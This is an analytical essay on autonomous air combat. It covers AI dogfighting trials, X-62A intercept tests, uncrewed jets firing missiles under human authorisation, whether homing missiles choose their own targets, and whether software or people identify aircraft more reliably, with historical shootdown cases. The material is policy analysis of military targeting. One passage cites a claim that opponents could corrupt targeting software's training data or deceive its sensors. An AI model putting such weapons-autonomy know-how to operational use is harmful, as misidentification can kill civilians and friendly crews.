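DARPA chose dogfighting as the test problem for its Air Combat Evolution programme, which aimed to increase trust in combat autonomy. It first held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether AI agents (programs that act on their own) could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. *AlphaDogfight Trials*, from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that built the simulated arena, describes them as preparation for the larger programme. In August 2020 an agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in the simulator. However, according to *Ready, Fire, Aim* (Browne, Harp and colleagues, 2025), the agent had perfect information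 about the opponent's position, speed and direction, and the pilot did not.

DARPA and the Air Force then moved to real aircraft. In September 2023 an AI agent flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, in a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16. Officials said the AI performed well in attack and defence but would not say who won, Defense One (2024) reported. The two jets exchanged data throughout, according to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'*, so the agent had information that no enemy would provide.

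The HAVE HEAT tests in April 2026 removed that advantage. The X-62A carried a Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that detects and tracks aircraft. The pod tracked a T-38 training jet and passed the data to an AI agent, which flew the X-62A into an intercept position. Lockheed Martin, which makes the pod and developed the agents, reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Integrating the agents with the aircraft and testing them on the ground took three months.

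The pod, rather than a missile's seeker, was following the target. Neither Lockheed Martin's account nor the Air Force's, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, mentions a weapon, even a simulated one. An intercept here meant reaching a position relative to the T-38. Neither account gives the number of failed attempts, so the 27 intercepts are not a success rate. Both also omit the distances involved and how hard the T-38 tried to get away.

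HAVE HEAT is good evidence that software can fly a fighter toward a real aircraft using a real sensor. It provides almost no evidence about whether software should choose the target, because the accounts mention only one target aircraft and the testers knew what it was. A test of target selection would put friendly, enemy and civilian aircraft in the same airspace, have the agent identify them, and count how often it attacked the wrong one or attacked when it should have held fire.

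In a second set of X-62A tests that month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, engineers installed another developer's agent and tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by operators, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). These tests were more relevant to target choice than the first set, because anyone who delegated that choice would depend on such limits. Some limits are much easier to enforce than others. During Kendall's flight, the AI had orders not to go below 10,000 feet, and he said it pulled up each time it reached that height and then returned to the fight. An altimeter can measure height, but a rule against attacking airliners works only if the software recognises an airliner. Whether machines or people do that more reliably is a separate dispute.

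Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that mock dogfights within visual range are now routine for AI and that combat beyond visual range is next. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme is aimed at beyond-visual-range combat between groups of aircraft. This work matters more for missiles than dogfighting does, because at long range the agent has to decide when to fire and at which aircraft, using incomplete and sometimes contradictory sensor reports. Those choices bring the software much closer to the engagement decision than flying a tight turn does.

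### Who ordered each live launch

Uncrewed jets have fired air-to-air missiles in several recent tests. The newest of these jets, which air forces call collaborative combat aircraft, are designed to fly and fight alongside crewed fighters.

On 30 November 2025 a Kizilelma uncrewed jet detected and tracked a jet-powered target drone, then shot it down with a Turkish-made radar missile, using its own radar to guide the shot. Nobody has published who authorised it. According to The Strategist, a crew member in one of the accompanying F-16s most likely did, because Baykar and the Turkish air force would have wanted tight control over a first test. The test shows that one uncrewed jet can carry out the technical steps from detection to hit, but not that it can tell an enemy from anyone else, since the testers had supplied the target.

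The Australian test in December 2025 had a much clearer chain of command. According to Boeing's account, summarised in The Strategist, the crew of a Super Hornet fighter detected, identified and tracked a target drone and shared the data. An operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a large radar aircraft, was in charge of the uncrewed MQ-28 Ghost Bat. The Ghost Bat manoeuvred into position and, once the operator gave permission, fired an AMRAAM that hit the drone. Because people identified the target and decided to fire, the test demonstrated teamwork between aircraft but did not test delegating those tasks to a machine.

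The first American shot came in July 2026, when Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury fired an AMRAAM over the Mojave Desert. *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, said the company's software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired "as instructed". The US Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the decision to release any weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator".

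In November 2026 a General Atomics YFQ-42A Vengeance fired an AMRAAM over the Navy's China Lake range, according to D'Urso (2026) in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*. In *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, Rogoway (2026) explains that carrying the missile inside the aircraft helps keep its radar signature small, but he does not identify who gave the order to fire. He quotes the Air Force as saying that earlier flights had checked that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely. The service's July statement about human operators covers the whole programme.

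Both American jets fired at simulated targets. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the second launch was against a "digital target". The missiles were real, so the tests could show that the aircraft released them safely and on command. But the seekers had no actual aircraft to find, so the tests could not show whether a missile would pick the right aircraft out of two. The published accounts also do not mention any jamming, the situation in which supporters most want machines to choose targets.

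General Dale White, who oversees the Air Force's programme, said the July test showed that these jets can carry out the steps of firing a weapon "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This is consistent with the promise of a human decision as long as the parameters limit the jet to one aircraft or one particular formation. If a pilot could specify an area and a type of enemy fighter, the software would choose the targets, and the jet would normally need the senior review under Directive 3000.09. The Air Force wants at least 500 of the first collaborative combat aircraft by 2032, according to Rogoway. It could widen the parameters without changing how the jets look.

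### Error and escalation at machine speed

The most damaging technical criticism comes partly from Byrnes himself, who joined three other Air Force officers eleven years after *Nightfall* to argue in *Ready, Fire, Aim* that the service was relying too heavily on autonomy. Browne and colleagues point out that cockpit displays sometimes show friendly aircraft as enemies, or tracks where nothing is flying. An experienced pilot can notice that the picture is unreliable and look for more information. The software also needs examples of how an enemy will fight, but the enemy hides its tactics until the war begins and can deliberately feed the software misleading signals.

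They call these problems closer to insurmountable barriers than to technical hurdles, which is too strong. As evidence, they say that Waymo had yet to deploy fully autonomous cars successfully, but by 2025 its driverless cars were carrying paying passengers in several American cities. HAVE HEAT has since begun to address the problem of using real sensors. The shortage of wartime examples is harder to overcome because test flights can't reveal what an enemy has kept secret.

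Kendall responds to the risk of error by arguing that people make mistakes too, and that an AI is never afraid or tired. He wants the military to verify that each system follows its rules, and suggests that a designated official certify it, much as authorities certify that aircraft are safe to fly. He also suggests a stricter limit on civilian harm than the law now sets for human decisions. These conditions are demanding enough that an air force that took them seriously might not delegate the decision to engage for years.

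Even a low error rate could add up across a fleet. Suppose 500 uncrewed jets each meet two unidentified aircraft a day, and their software wrongly fires once in 10,000 encounters. The fleet would average one wrong shot every ten days. Pilots with the same error rate would make as many mistakes, but usually for reasons that differ from pilot to pilot. Jets with identical software could all make the same mistake on the same morning, before anyone grounded them. Byrnes proposed in 2014 that jets should pass lessons to one another in near real time, which would spread a wrong lesson just as quickly.

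*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by ARI, a US group that campaigns for AI safeguards, argues that an opponent could deliberately cause such errors by corrupting the training data or deceiving the sensors. It also rejects the compromise of letting the machine act while a person supervises (a "human on the loop"), arguing that short decision times and people's tendency to trust automation turn supervision into rubber-stamping. If so, supervision offers little protection in the fast engagements that supporters cite as the reason to delegate.

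A wrong shot could also start or widen a war. An uncrewed jet on patrol near a disputed border might mistake a surveillance aircraft for an attacker and fire. If the other side's jets are also allowed to shoot without approval, they could launch their own missiles before the first one arrives, and the two governments would learn of the battle after it had begun. Elsa Kania, an analyst quoted by Coffee or Die, warned in 2020 that Chinese weapons with AI could add to threats to strategic stability, and that China's military might rush unsafe or untested systems into use. Competition could push the United States into the same haste. The hidden switch Kendall mentioned makes the danger worse, because if nobody can tell whether an opponent's jets need permission to fire, each side has a reason to assume that they don't.

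Supporters can answer that an air force need not delegate the decision to fire everywhere or all the time. It could require human approval for every shot in a crisis and lift the requirement only in wartime, in airspace closed to other traffic, which is one way to read Baykar's plan. Kendall's career includes a precedent. In 1975 he served in Europe with a Hawk battery, which fired missiles at aircraft from the ground, and his console had a switch that would have let the system fire by itself. He told CSIS, "We never, ever put that switch on automatic."

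That precedent comes from a tense peace, when nobody was shooting at the battery. Kendall expects opponents to loosen their rules as a battle gets harder, and his own side would face the same pressure. Certification would not remove the danger of escalation either, because escalation also depends on how the other side's software responds. An official can test whether an American jet follows its rules, but neither side can test its jets against the other's real software before a war.

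## Does a missile that locks on after launch choose its own target?

Letting software choose targets would be a smaller step if some missiles already chose their own. When an AMRAAM's seeker switches on in flight, its software picks out an aircraft, and nobody checks whether it is the one the pilot fired at. Under US policy, the missile is finding a target that a person has already chosen, while some critics say the missile is making the choice. Which is right depends largely on how many aircraft the seeker can detect at that moment.

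### The official reasoning

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, apply the official reasoning to a shot beyond visual range. Scharre was a principal author of the 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons, and Horowitz later ran the office that revised it. They write that a missile that locks on after launch looks for anything that fits its parameters, so the pilot controls the result by using tactics and procedures to ensure that only the intended targets are in view when the seeker switches on.

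The AMRAAM receives its target's position and direction of movement, so their claim that a missile that locks on after launch has no specific data on the aircraft it is meant to hit goes slightly too far. But this information only helps the missile search in the right place, and would not distinguish the target from another aircraft flying there.

Scharre and Horowitz trace locking on after launch back to the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War that ran straight for 400 metres before it began homing on the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews fired it at a ship they had already found, because firing it into open sea would have wasted it. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that crews used the Wren much like an unguided projectile, with a sensor added to correct their aim. The comparison works well for a lone ship, but in a convoy the torpedo might have turned toward a different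 ship. That mattered little if every ship nearby was an enemy's, but a missile that turns toward a different aircraft is a much more serious problem in airspace that fighters share with airliners.

Scharre has also compared a homing missile to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect", as Lipton (2023) reports. The comparison supports the official view, since a police dog doesn't decide whom to arrest. But a dog that loses sight of the suspect may run down a bystander. Its handler can at least try to call it back, whereas crews generally cannot recall a homing munition.

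### Twenty seconds without updates

The size and position of the acquisition basket depend on where the missile is when the seeker switches on, which way the seeker points, how wide its view is and how far away it can detect a given aircraft. In the standard radar equation, detection range grows with the fourth root of how strongly an object reflects radar, so an airliner that reflected 100 times as much as a small fighter would be detectable about three times as far away. A crew that planned only around the fighter could overlook an airliner well behind it that the seeker could also detect.

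The crew also has to predict where the target will be. Suppose data-link updates stop 20 seconds before the seeker switches on, and the target flies at 300 metres a second. It could then be anywhere within 6 km of its last known position, a circle of about 113 square kilometres. This is an upper limit, because an aircraft needs time to turn.

Suppose a second aircraft is inside the circle. Its position does not rule it out, because the target could have flown there too. The target may also have turned or changed speed, so direction and speed are weaker evidence than they were when the last update arrived. If the seeker detects both aircraft, the software has to pick one. If the seeker detects only the second aircraft, because the target has left its view, the software's only candidate is the wrong aircraft, and the sensor data may look normal.

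How often this happens depends on the traffic. If other aircraft were scattered at random, with one for every 1,000 square kilometres, the chance of at least one being inside the circle would be about 11%. With one for every 10,000 square kilometres, it would be about 1% for the same missile and an equally skilled crew. Random scatter understates the risk in a battle, because fighters fly in formation and friendly fighters may be closing in on the same enemy. The pilot's choice therefore takes effect only if a prediction about which aircraft will be in the circle is correct. A narrow field of view makes that prediction easier to get right, but doesn't help the missile tell the chosen aircraft from another.

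A working data link helps most. If the last update arrives two seconds before the seeker switches on, the target can have moved only 600 metres, and the circle shrinks to about one square kilometre, a hundredth of its former size. The software can then reject an aircraft 3 km away even if the seeker detects it. This works only if the launching aircraft is still tracking the right target accurately, and it does not distinguish between two aircraft flying 300 metres apart.

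Narrowing the search to a circle with a radius of 3 km would cut the area to a quarter of the original. The seeker would come across fewer stray aircraft, but it would also miss the target more often, so an air force short of missiles has a reason to prefer the wider search.

A recogniser designed to reject other types of aircraft makes the missile less likely to attack a stray airliner, but it gives little protection to a stray fighter of the target's type. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it accepts 90% of fighters of that type and 5% of airliners. If a stray airliner is the only aircraft in view, the missile attacks it one time in 20, whereas a missile that accepted any aircraft would attack it every time. If the stray is a fighter of the target's type, the recogniser accepts it nine times in ten, and the fighter may belong to the crew's own side if both sides fly that type. Scharre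 and Horowitz suggest that a weapon may eventually be able to identify one specific aircraft by its unique signature. The missile could then search for the particular aircraft the pilot chose, and control would depend much less on there being no other aircraft near the target.

### Finding or choosing

Gubrud (2015), of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues that a missile that locks on after launch does make a decision, because its software scores how well a sensor signal matches a target description and compares the score with a threshold. Designers cannot set the threshold at complete certainty, because the missile would then never hit anything. Gubrud calls a weapon "operationally autonomous" once it needs no further human intervention to complete an engagement, and he includes missiles fired before their seekers are in range of the target. He writes that when such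 a missile works as its user intended, this means only that it has not malfunctioned yet.

Gubrud says that Scharre and Horowitz prefer to reserve the word "decision" for people. They also argue that a definition of autonomous weapons that includes large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong, because it misses what is new about future ones. This is a reasonable argument about how to use a word, but it is not evidence about what happens when two aircraft are in the basket. Gubrud would accept that many existing missiles are autonomous and have a treaty list the kinds that remain legal.

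Some campaigners were more cautious about the label. The debate at the time centred on the LRASM, an American anti-ship missile designed to find an enemy fleet and pick out one ship in it without contacting its operators. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Missile systems and human control* reports that Human Rights Watch and others called such missiles "precursors" to fully autonomous weapons.

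Gubrud's definition is also too broad to settle the dispute over air-to-air missiles. Taken literally, it covers both a Sidewinder that was already following the pilot's target at launch and a missile sent to search for any target it can find. A more useful test is whether a different output from the recognition software could have sent the missile to a different aircraft. If the basket contains only the chosen target, a software error can cause a miss but can't send the missile to another aircraft. An error can do so when the basket contains two aircraft, and the software is then selecting a target in the ordinary sense. If procedures leave the chosen target alone in the basket in 97 shots out of 100, the crew's choice determines which aircraft the missile can attack in those 97, and the software helps determine it in the other three.

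The Pentagon's definition of "target selection" does not settle the question. In the 2012 text that Gubrud quotes, the term meant the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, which suggests a judgment about whether to attack. The Department of Defense now defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement, a word that also describes what recognition software does. BAE Systems' *What is autonomous engagement* lists target identification and target prioritisation among the steps a guided weapon carries out after launch. Semi-autonomous weapons may do both, as long as they rank only targets an operator has selected.

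### Five cases

The table applies the 2023 US definitions, on a plain reading, to five kinds of shot.

| Case | What people settle before launch | What they leave to the software | US category |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seeker locks on before launch | Which aircraft to attack | Following it | Semi-autonomous |
| The pilot fires at one aircraft, and the seeker locks on in flight | Which aircraft to attack, and roughly where it will be | Finding it again | Semi-autonomous, if procedures aim to keep other aircraft out of the basket |
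| The pilot fires at a particular flight of four | Which group to attack | Which of the four to hit | Semi-autonomous |
| The missile loses its target and attacks another aircraft | The original target | The replacement | Depends on what designers and users intended |
| The missile searches an area for any aircraft of one type | The type and the area | Which aircraft to attack, if any | Autonomous |

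Lock-on before launch is the easiest case. Gubrud wants a person to confirm that the sensor data show the selected target. A Sidewinder pilot does something close to this by pointing the seeker, hearing the tone and then firing.

When a missile is fired at a single aircraft and locks on after launch, its category depends on the crew's procedures. The Pentagon softened its general standard for testing, training and procedures in 2023. Scharre (2023) noted that these measures once had to "ensure" that a weapon functioned properly and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will.

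For a shot at several aircraft, the category depends on whether they form a "specific target group". A particular flight is such a group, but a type of aircraft is not. Firing at a group can make a missile look more accurate than it is, because the crew has accepted more aircraft as correct targets. If the software picks at random between one chosen target and a stray aircraft in the basket, it picks the stray half the time. With four chosen targets and one stray, it picks the stray one time in five, even though the seeker is no better.

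A group of targets can also break up before the weapon arrives. Tan describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. Aircraft can separate much faster. In the 46-second shot described earlier, two fighters that turned in opposite directions at launch could end up almost 28 km apart. As long as the launching aircraft tracks both fighters, the group can still be identified as those two aircraft. Once it loses the tracks, the missile can only look for aircraft that resemble them, which is close to searching for a type of aircraft.

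When a missile loses its target and attacks another aircraft, it may have failed or worked as designed, and the flight path and wreckage could look the same either way. The Pentagon uses the term "unintended engagement" for an attack on something that commanders or operators did not mean to target. Such a failure does not make a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous. The weapon would be autonomous if its designers wrote the software to find a new target whenever the first one escaped, and users meant it to work that way.

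Software that tries to recover a lost target by accepting the nearest aircraft it finds is harder to classify. Its designers may intend it to attack only the aircraft the pilot selected, which would make the missile formally semi-autonomous. In crowded airspace, however, it would often act like a weapon designed to find replacement targets. The Pentagon requires a weapon to break off or get operator input when it cannot finish an engagement as intended. That rule points toward a stricter design, which ends the attack when nothing matches the original target well enough.

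The Pentagon has allowed a weapon to do a good deal of searching and still be classed as semi-autonomous. In 2013 Gubrud asked officials whether the LRASM counted as autonomous, and they did not answer. A *New York Times* reporter later got confirmation that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. Gubrud found it unclear what the missile would have to do to count as fully autonomous. An air-to-air missile that searched for one chosen aircraft among several others could probably be classed as semi-autonomous too.

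### The Harpy comparison

A missile sent to find any aircraft of one type would resemble the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into an enemy radar when it finds one. Its operators know what kind of target it will attack but not which one. Tan considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, although it dates from the early 1990s. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* contrasts it with many other loitering munitions, whose operators reportedly must authorise each strike and can call it off. According to Scharre and Horowitz, US forces also had an area-search weapon in the 1980s, a loitering anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, which they gave up in the 1990s.

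Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, drawing on a book by Scharre, compares the Harpy with HARM, a homing missile that also attacks radars. A person directs HARM at a target, and the missile has only a short flight in which to find it. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes a pilot firing such a missile at a particular radar that the pilot believes is a legitimate target. The missile switches on its seeker in flight and destroys the radar it detects. Nobody supervises it after launch, even though the radar might be on the roof of a school or hospital. Both weapons finish the attack alone, but a person has a particular radar in mind when launching HARM, whereas the Harpy searches for one over a wider area and for longer.

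An air-to-air missile that searched for a type of fighter would have minutes at most, so it would encounter far fewer possible targets than a loitering munition and have fewer chances to attack the wrong one. Its target would also be unlikely to be next to a school. But each identification would rest on weaker evidence. A loitering munition can recognise an air-defence radar by its transmissions, whereas a fighter's shape shows its type but not whose it is.

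The same missile can belong to either category. In The Telegraph's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute, said that the first version of Britain's Brimstone missile can "go and find and kill tanks" in an area its operators assign. Its designers expected crews to be able to fire it in the general direction of the enemy on a Cold War battlefield. Over Syria and Iraq, however, the rules of engagement required British crews to identify the target by eye and lock on before launch, so they could not use a later version's ability to search, UST Media reports.

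### Where each view draws the line

People who believe that the launching pilot makes the decision distinguish between firing at a particular aircraft or flight and sending a missile to search for a type of aircraft. They can accept hitting the wrong aircraft as an accident if the crew chose a target and took proper care.

Supporters of meaningful human control would reject some shots that this rule allows. They could accept lock-on after launch in empty airspace with a working link, but object if the crew fired the same missile across an air route and turned away. Gubrud would never let an autonomous weapon seek a general class of target. He also proposes that weapons that still need a person's approval keep an encrypted record of each decision and the data behind it, so that inspectors could verify that someone was in control. To meet that standard, an air-to-air missile would have to send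 its seeker data back to the crew before it attacked.

People who would let machines choose targets have less need to distinguish finding a target from choosing one. If software identified enemy fighters more reliably than crews did, Kendall's argument would allow a missile to search for them, and the error rate would matter more than this distinction.

Learned recognition does not by itself change any of these distinctions. Scharre and Horowitz treat a machine's complexity as separate from which tasks people leave to it. But better recognition does weaken a practical barrier, because a seeker that cannot tell one type of fighter from another is of no use for hunting a single type. A recogniser good enough to reject the wrong type during an ordinary shot may also be good enough to search for the right type without a pilot choosing the target, which would leave orders and procedures as the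 main restraint.

It also exposes an ambiguity in the Pentagon's rule. Crews are supposed to maximise the probability that "the only targets" in the basket are the ones an operator selected. If "targets" means every aircraft there, a crew that fires into busy airspace and relies on the recogniser to reject airliners does not comply, however accurate the software is. If it means only aircraft that the missile would attack, software that is good at rejecting airliners helps the crew comply, and crews have less need to wait for a clear sky. The Pentagon could resolve this by defining "targets". It could also set a minimum probability and specify how long a scattered flight remains a group.

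The answer depends partly on design choices, including how far from the expected position the software will accept a target, whether the missile carries any description of the particular aircraft, and what it does when nothing matches. Testers could check the last of these without publishing any code. They could fire at one drone with a second nearby, move the first out of view before the seeker switches on, and record whether the missile attacks the second drone or nothing at all. A missile that regularly attacked the second drone would be choosing a replacement target, regardless of what its designers intended.

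## Do machines or people identify aircraft more reliably?

A missile that picks its own replacement target is much less dangerous if its software can tell enemy aircraft from all others. Frank Kendall's argument for letting software choose targets also depends on this ability, since he would allow it only once machines outperform people at their best. Nobody appears to have published an error rate for either people or software in air combat. Most of the evidence about people comes from inquiries into disasters, and most of the evidence about software comes from laboratories and test ranges.

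In the three best-documented disasters, someone on the side that fired already had information pointing to the aircraft's correct identity. Better recognition software would have helped in all three only if people had been willing to act on its output.

### Korean Air Lines 007

On 31 August 1983 a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 left Anchorage for Seoul with 269 people on board and soon began to drift north of its route. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, later investigated the flight. Its *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* reports no evidence that the crew noticed the deviation, which lasted more than five hours. Soviet fighters tried and failed to intercept the aircraft over the Kamchatka Peninsula. Over an hour later, near Sakhalin Island, a fighter pilot fired two missiles at it on orders from the ground. At least one hit, and everyone on board died. The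 commanders who gave the order assumed the aircraft was an RC-135, an American reconnaissance plane.

An RC-135 had been flying northeast of Kamchatka, close enough to the airliner for Soviet controllers to confuse the two, and they continued to treat the 747 as an RC-135 as it flew on. Nine minutes before the missile hit, an air defence officer remarked that the intruder might be a passenger aircraft. His colleagues were unsure whether it was showing lights, and one reasoned that without lights it could not be carrying passengers. The fighter pilot later said that its beacon had been flashing. When the 747 climbed from 33,000 to 35,000 feet, commanders thought it was trying to escape. Nobody called the crew on the radio distress frequency. The command centres had little time because the aircraft was about to leave Soviet airspace, and they did not make exhaustive efforts to identify it.

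Modern recognition software could probably have told the two aircraft apart. A 747 of that period was about 70 metres long and an RC-135 about 42. A high-resolution radar measures an aircraft along the line of sight, so from behind it measures length. The fighter pilot said he could see the aircraft but not identify its type, because Soviet pilots did not study foreign airliners. Engineers could have included airliners in a recogniser's training examples.

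It is less certain that a correct label would have stopped the attack. The commanders were concerned with the aircraft's position relative to the border as well as its identity, and they had already heard one suggestion that it was an airliner. In a newspaper column, *Revisiting Korean Airlines Flight 007*, Hughes (1996) argued that a later interview with the pilot, Gennadi Osipovich, confirmed that the Soviets knew they were shooting down a civilian aircraft. If he was right, a recogniser would not have saved it. But Osipovich told the inquiry that he had no idea it was a passenger plane. The inquiry is the better guide to what the commanders believed, because it had transcripts of their conversations, whereas the column relied on one man's account 13 years later.

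### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. Like a fighter crew engaging beyond visual range, the ship's crew had to identify an aircraft they could not see, using instruments and one another's reports. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and they mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter.

The airliner was climbing at low speed along a civil air route. The crew believed it was descending at a fighter's speed, possibly to attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, found in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that the ship's recordings showed a steady climb and a civil transponder code, and that its Aegis combat system had worked as designed.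 A crew member had reported a military transponder code associated with F-14s, which may have come from another aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. Fogarty thought that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major part.

Software that measured the target's length could have cast doubt on the F-14 label, because an Airbus A300 is almost three times as long as an F-14. A much simpler aid might also have been enough, such as an arrow on the main display showing that the target's altitude was rising. The ship's computer already held the altitude readings, and the arrow would have needed no machine learning, but a programmer would have had to foresee that a crew under stress might get the direction wrong.

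People in the chain of command also treated uncertainty as a reason to fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Admiral William Crowe, then the top US military officer, as saying that the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft "had not come to participate in the ongoing surface action". It also reports that the Navy faulted another officer for not adequately verifying the information he passed to the captain. If a captain needs proof that an aircraft is harmless, a recogniser helps only when it can confidently identify the aircraft as an airliner. A result of "unknown" would have left this captain without that proof.

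### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

The crews in the first two cases misread distant or unfamiliar aircraft, but trained pilots can also misidentify aircraft after flying close enough to look. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 pilots flew close to two helicopters over northern Iraq, identified them as Hinds, a Soviet-designed type that Iraq flew, and shot them down. The helicopters were US Army Black Hawks, and all 26 people on board died.

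The pilots had first queried the helicopters electronically, but this did not establish that they were friendly. Air Force investigators could only suggest possible reasons, including a wrong code setting and faulty equipment, according to the Wikipedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*. After the query, the lead pilot flew past at about 450 knots, roughly 150 metres above the helicopters and 300 metres to their left, while they followed a deep valley at 130 knots. If they were all heading the same way, he was within a kilometre of the helicopters for about 11 seconds, and they were behind him for half of that time. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks that made them look more like Hinds, which have stub wings for weapons.

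Better recognition software would have helped more clearly in this case than in the other two historical cases. Knowing the type would have been enough, because the Americans flew Black Hawks in the area and the Iraqis did not. A camera can record the whole pass and software can examine every frame, whereas a pilot must also fly the aircraft. Radar echoes can also help tell the two helicopters apart, because a Hind's main rotor has five blades and a Black Hawk's has four. The software might still have made the pilot's mistake if its training examples included no Black Hawks with external tanks.

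GAO, the US Congress's audit office, told legislators in 1998 that an AWACS radar aircraft over Turkey was responsible for warning and controlling aircraft in the operation, including the Black Hawks. A controller who connected the pilots' unknown contacts with those helicopters could also have called off the attack. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the Air Force's inquiry, found that the inquiry had concentrated on command-and-control problems like this, including people's lack of knowledge. Recognition software in the fighters would have given the pilots a second chance to catch a mistake that began elsewhere.

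### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

US officials have acknowledged two friendly-fire incidents involving American fighters in the war with Iran, but have described only one as an attack by another aircraft. Neither incident has a public inquiry report comparable to those on the earlier cases.

In the first incident, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March, and all six crew members survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests missiles fired from the ground. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed people who believe that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, and Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft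 lost or damaged* (2026) later stated this as fact. CENTCOM declined to comment on the Kuwaiti fighters. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses without saying who fired.

If a Kuwaiti pilot did shoot down the three F-15s, recognising the type would probably have been enough to prevent it, because Iran does not fly the F-15. Recognition software would have had to distinguish the F-15 from other large twin-tailed fighters that Iran has flown, such as the F-14 and MiG-29. This is harder than telling an F-14 from an Airbus, but developers are trying to make this kind of distinction. The loss of three jets in one incident also suggests that whoever fired repeated the same mistake with each target. If a ground battery fired, the same recognition problem would arise with different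 sensors.

In the second incident, an American F-16 crashed on 4 December, after Iranian forces had launched drones and missiles toward shipping and American forces around the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and survived. Two days later, CENTCOM said its preliminary assessment was that the crash followed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. Slayton adds that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. The New York Times had reported that investigators' leading theory was a shot from a second F-16, according to DeCamp (2026) in *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire*.

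CENTCOM's phrase does not specify the kind of mistake. The other crew may have taken the F-16 for an enemy, in which case a better recogniser in their aircraft could have warned them. They may have known which contact was the F-16 but selected the wrong track, which a recogniser would catch only if it checked the track again before launch. Or they may have fired at a drone, and the missile's seeker may have picked up the F-16 instead, which only better target discrimination in the missile or a clearer acquisition basket would have prevented. Until the findings of the full investigation are available, the case does not support any particular remedy.

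In a slightly earlier case, the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024, after hours of defending against drones and missiles from Yemen. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes a data link that kept dropping out and problems with the radars of both the ship and a supporting radar aircraft. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that the Navy's inquiry found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Recognition software might have been less affected by pressure than the crew, but the same incomplete data would have limited its ability to identify the aircraft.

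### What software has achieved in tests

Some published scores for software are higher than any accuracy rate that could be inferred for people from these inquiries, but the software's tests were much easier than combat. The most relevant recent figure is for the Chinese missile-seeker model, which TechRadar reported scored more than 90% on simulated targets. Real fighters may not give off heat in the way the simulation's programmers expected.

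A single accuracy figure also combines two kinds of mistake. A recogniser that is wrong ten times in a hundred may have missed ten enemy fighters, which wastes missiles, or labelled ten other aircraft as enemy fighters, which could kill the people in them. Two recognisers that are both 90% accurate could therefore pose very different levels of danger to an airliner.

The American flight tests of 2026 do not show how often learned software would confuse a friend with an enemy. The accounts of the HAVE HEAT intercepts mention no second aircraft that the software could have confused with its target, and Lockheed Martin has published no error rate for the model that identified transmitters from an F-35.

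An older American result suggests that a good test score may not carry over to different conditions. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target recogniser that had seemed to perform well. It was trained on data from one sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Its apparent accuracy was about 90%, but it was right only about 25% of the time, according to Defense One. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

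He gave this account in a talk, and there is no published test report showing how many images the Air Force used or which of the changes caused the poor result. The targets were also on the ground, and recognition software has improved greatly since 2021, so the 25% figure is not a reliable measure of what current systems can do. The case is still a useful warning about testing, because the developers did not learn of the weakness until someone changed the conditions.

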